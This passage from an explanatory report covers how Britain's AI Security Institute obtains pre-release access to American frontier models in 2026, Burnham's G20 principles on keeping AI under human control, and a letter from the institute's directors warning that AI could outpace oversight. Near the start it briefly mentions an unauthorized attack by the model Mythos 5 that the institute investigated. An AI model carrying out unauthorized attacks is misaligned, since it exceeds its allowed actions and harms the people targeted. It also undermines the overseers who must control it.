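| Mythos 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | Vetted organizations | Not disclosed on its product page |

Anthropic no longer describes Mythos 5.2 as limited to American organizations, and security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.1 too. That suggests a wider release, but access for British customers is different from giving government testers a model before release. The institute was also investigating an unauthorized attack by the older Mythos 5 in October, so it must have had access to that model or to records of its behavior. None of this establishes that, after the reversal, the institute tested a new Anthropic model before its release. GPT-6 Astra remains the clearest confirmed case of pre-release testing from that autumn, and it came before the request became public.

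### Britain's answer

Narayan was due to speak in London on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report. According to Butcher, he planned to warn that the leading AI companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. Britain had just recovered its access by lobbying a president who preferred companies to police themselves, and Butcher expected the two governments to clash.

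Others wanted to go further. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD in September to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sponsored a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict its possible precursors. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She thought it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

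A law requiring companies to submit models would have helped in only some of these cases. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, which would give it some leverage in cases such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. That condition would not initially have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not at first offer it to anyone in Britain. In June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both a British legal demand and the American directive that barred foreigners from the model. Sobel's bill dealt with development inside Britain, whereas the disputed models came from American companies. British legislation could help the institute deal with a reluctant company, but protecting it from the White House would require an agreement with Washington.

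The institute can also do some work without American permission. It can test open-weight models on its own computers, as it did with Kimi K3, alongside the US center, in July. It can also study ways of controlling and checking AI systems, or help other countries test theirs. This work keeps the staff skilled and covers models that criminals can download, which is especially important for cybersecurity. But the institute would learn late what the strongest closed models can do. If the US center's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 is typical, a tester restricted to open-weight models would see only abilities that American customers already had.

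Burnham's own answer was to take the question to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He had promised at the United Nations in September to seek common safety standards. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
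- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The technology serves the public, and dangerous uses stay out of the wrong hands.

The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The budget had already added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

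The third principle comes closest to the September dispute. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would give them earlier and deeper access than an institute gets by waiting for each company to hand over a model. Yet the same announcement only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would accept his principles. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene, but he did not name a company that had agreed to be checked.

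### The institute's letter of 29 November

Burnham based part of his case on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The official copy (AI Security Institute, 2026) is four pages long and dated 29 November. Burnham published it the next day after reading two passages aloud to the committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes both passages.

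In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second, they warned that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", potentially causing serious harm, but again stressed their uncertainty.

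The directors also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This judgment about the tools for controlling models goes well beyond the institute's usual reports on how a particular model performed.

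The letter is relevant to the argument about the British name change. The government's February 2025 press release on the new "security" institute did not mention loss of control, but less than two years later the institute made it central to its advice to the prime minister. The letter also makes the September request look more harmful, because an outside body cannot judge well whether companies are losing control of their strongest systems if it sees those systems only after release. Regular pre-release access would address only part of that problem, because companies can use a model internally for months before offering it to anyone.

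### Who learned first about the weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a discovery that tested the American argument for going first more severely. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies wrote that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

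Britain's national cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* in The Record, a cybersecurity news service. The agency confirmed that the finding was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. So the companies' information reached London through Washington, by way of the two countries' security agencies, and the UK institute is not known to have been involved.

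Telling one government first was easier to defend in this case than in September, because the finding could help an attacker anywhere and each additional person who knew the method increased the danger. Britain received enough to check the claim before the public heard of it, but it depended on the American government's decision to pass the news on.

### Whether the new names played a part

No official who explained the September request mentioned the name or duties of either institute. ONCD made the request, and the reports do not name the US center or the Commerce Department as its author. The center's latest name change came after the request, so it cannot have been the cause.

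The timing is also evidence against the renamings as the cause. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name 19 months before Politico's story, and the United States had done so more than 15 months before. Between the renamings and the story, the two institutes received deeper access to American models than ever before, and the British tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra ahead of their release. If the new names had made Washington unwilling to share, this should have been evident in 2025. The reluctance appeared only after April 2026, when Mythos Preview demonstrated how well a model could attack software, and the first restrictions applied to Anthropic's models of that class.

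The renaming may have contributed indirectly to the restrictions, because a government that describes AI testing as a security matter may find it natural to let security officials decide who sees the models and to sort foreign testers by nationality and alliance. Both governments had moved toward describing testing that way in 2025. The June bar rested on national security powers, and the September request came from a cybersecurity office. But both institutes had taken on work on weapons and cyberattacks while they still had "safety" in their names, and officials who already regarded the models as potential weapons did not need the institutes to be renamed in order to restrict access.

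Britain may have renamed its institute partly to suit Washington, though nobody has proved this. By choosing the name "AI Security Institute", Britain showed American officials that it shared their main concern, but in September they still wanted British testers to wait for access to models. According to the available accounts, a minister's lobbying restored access in October.
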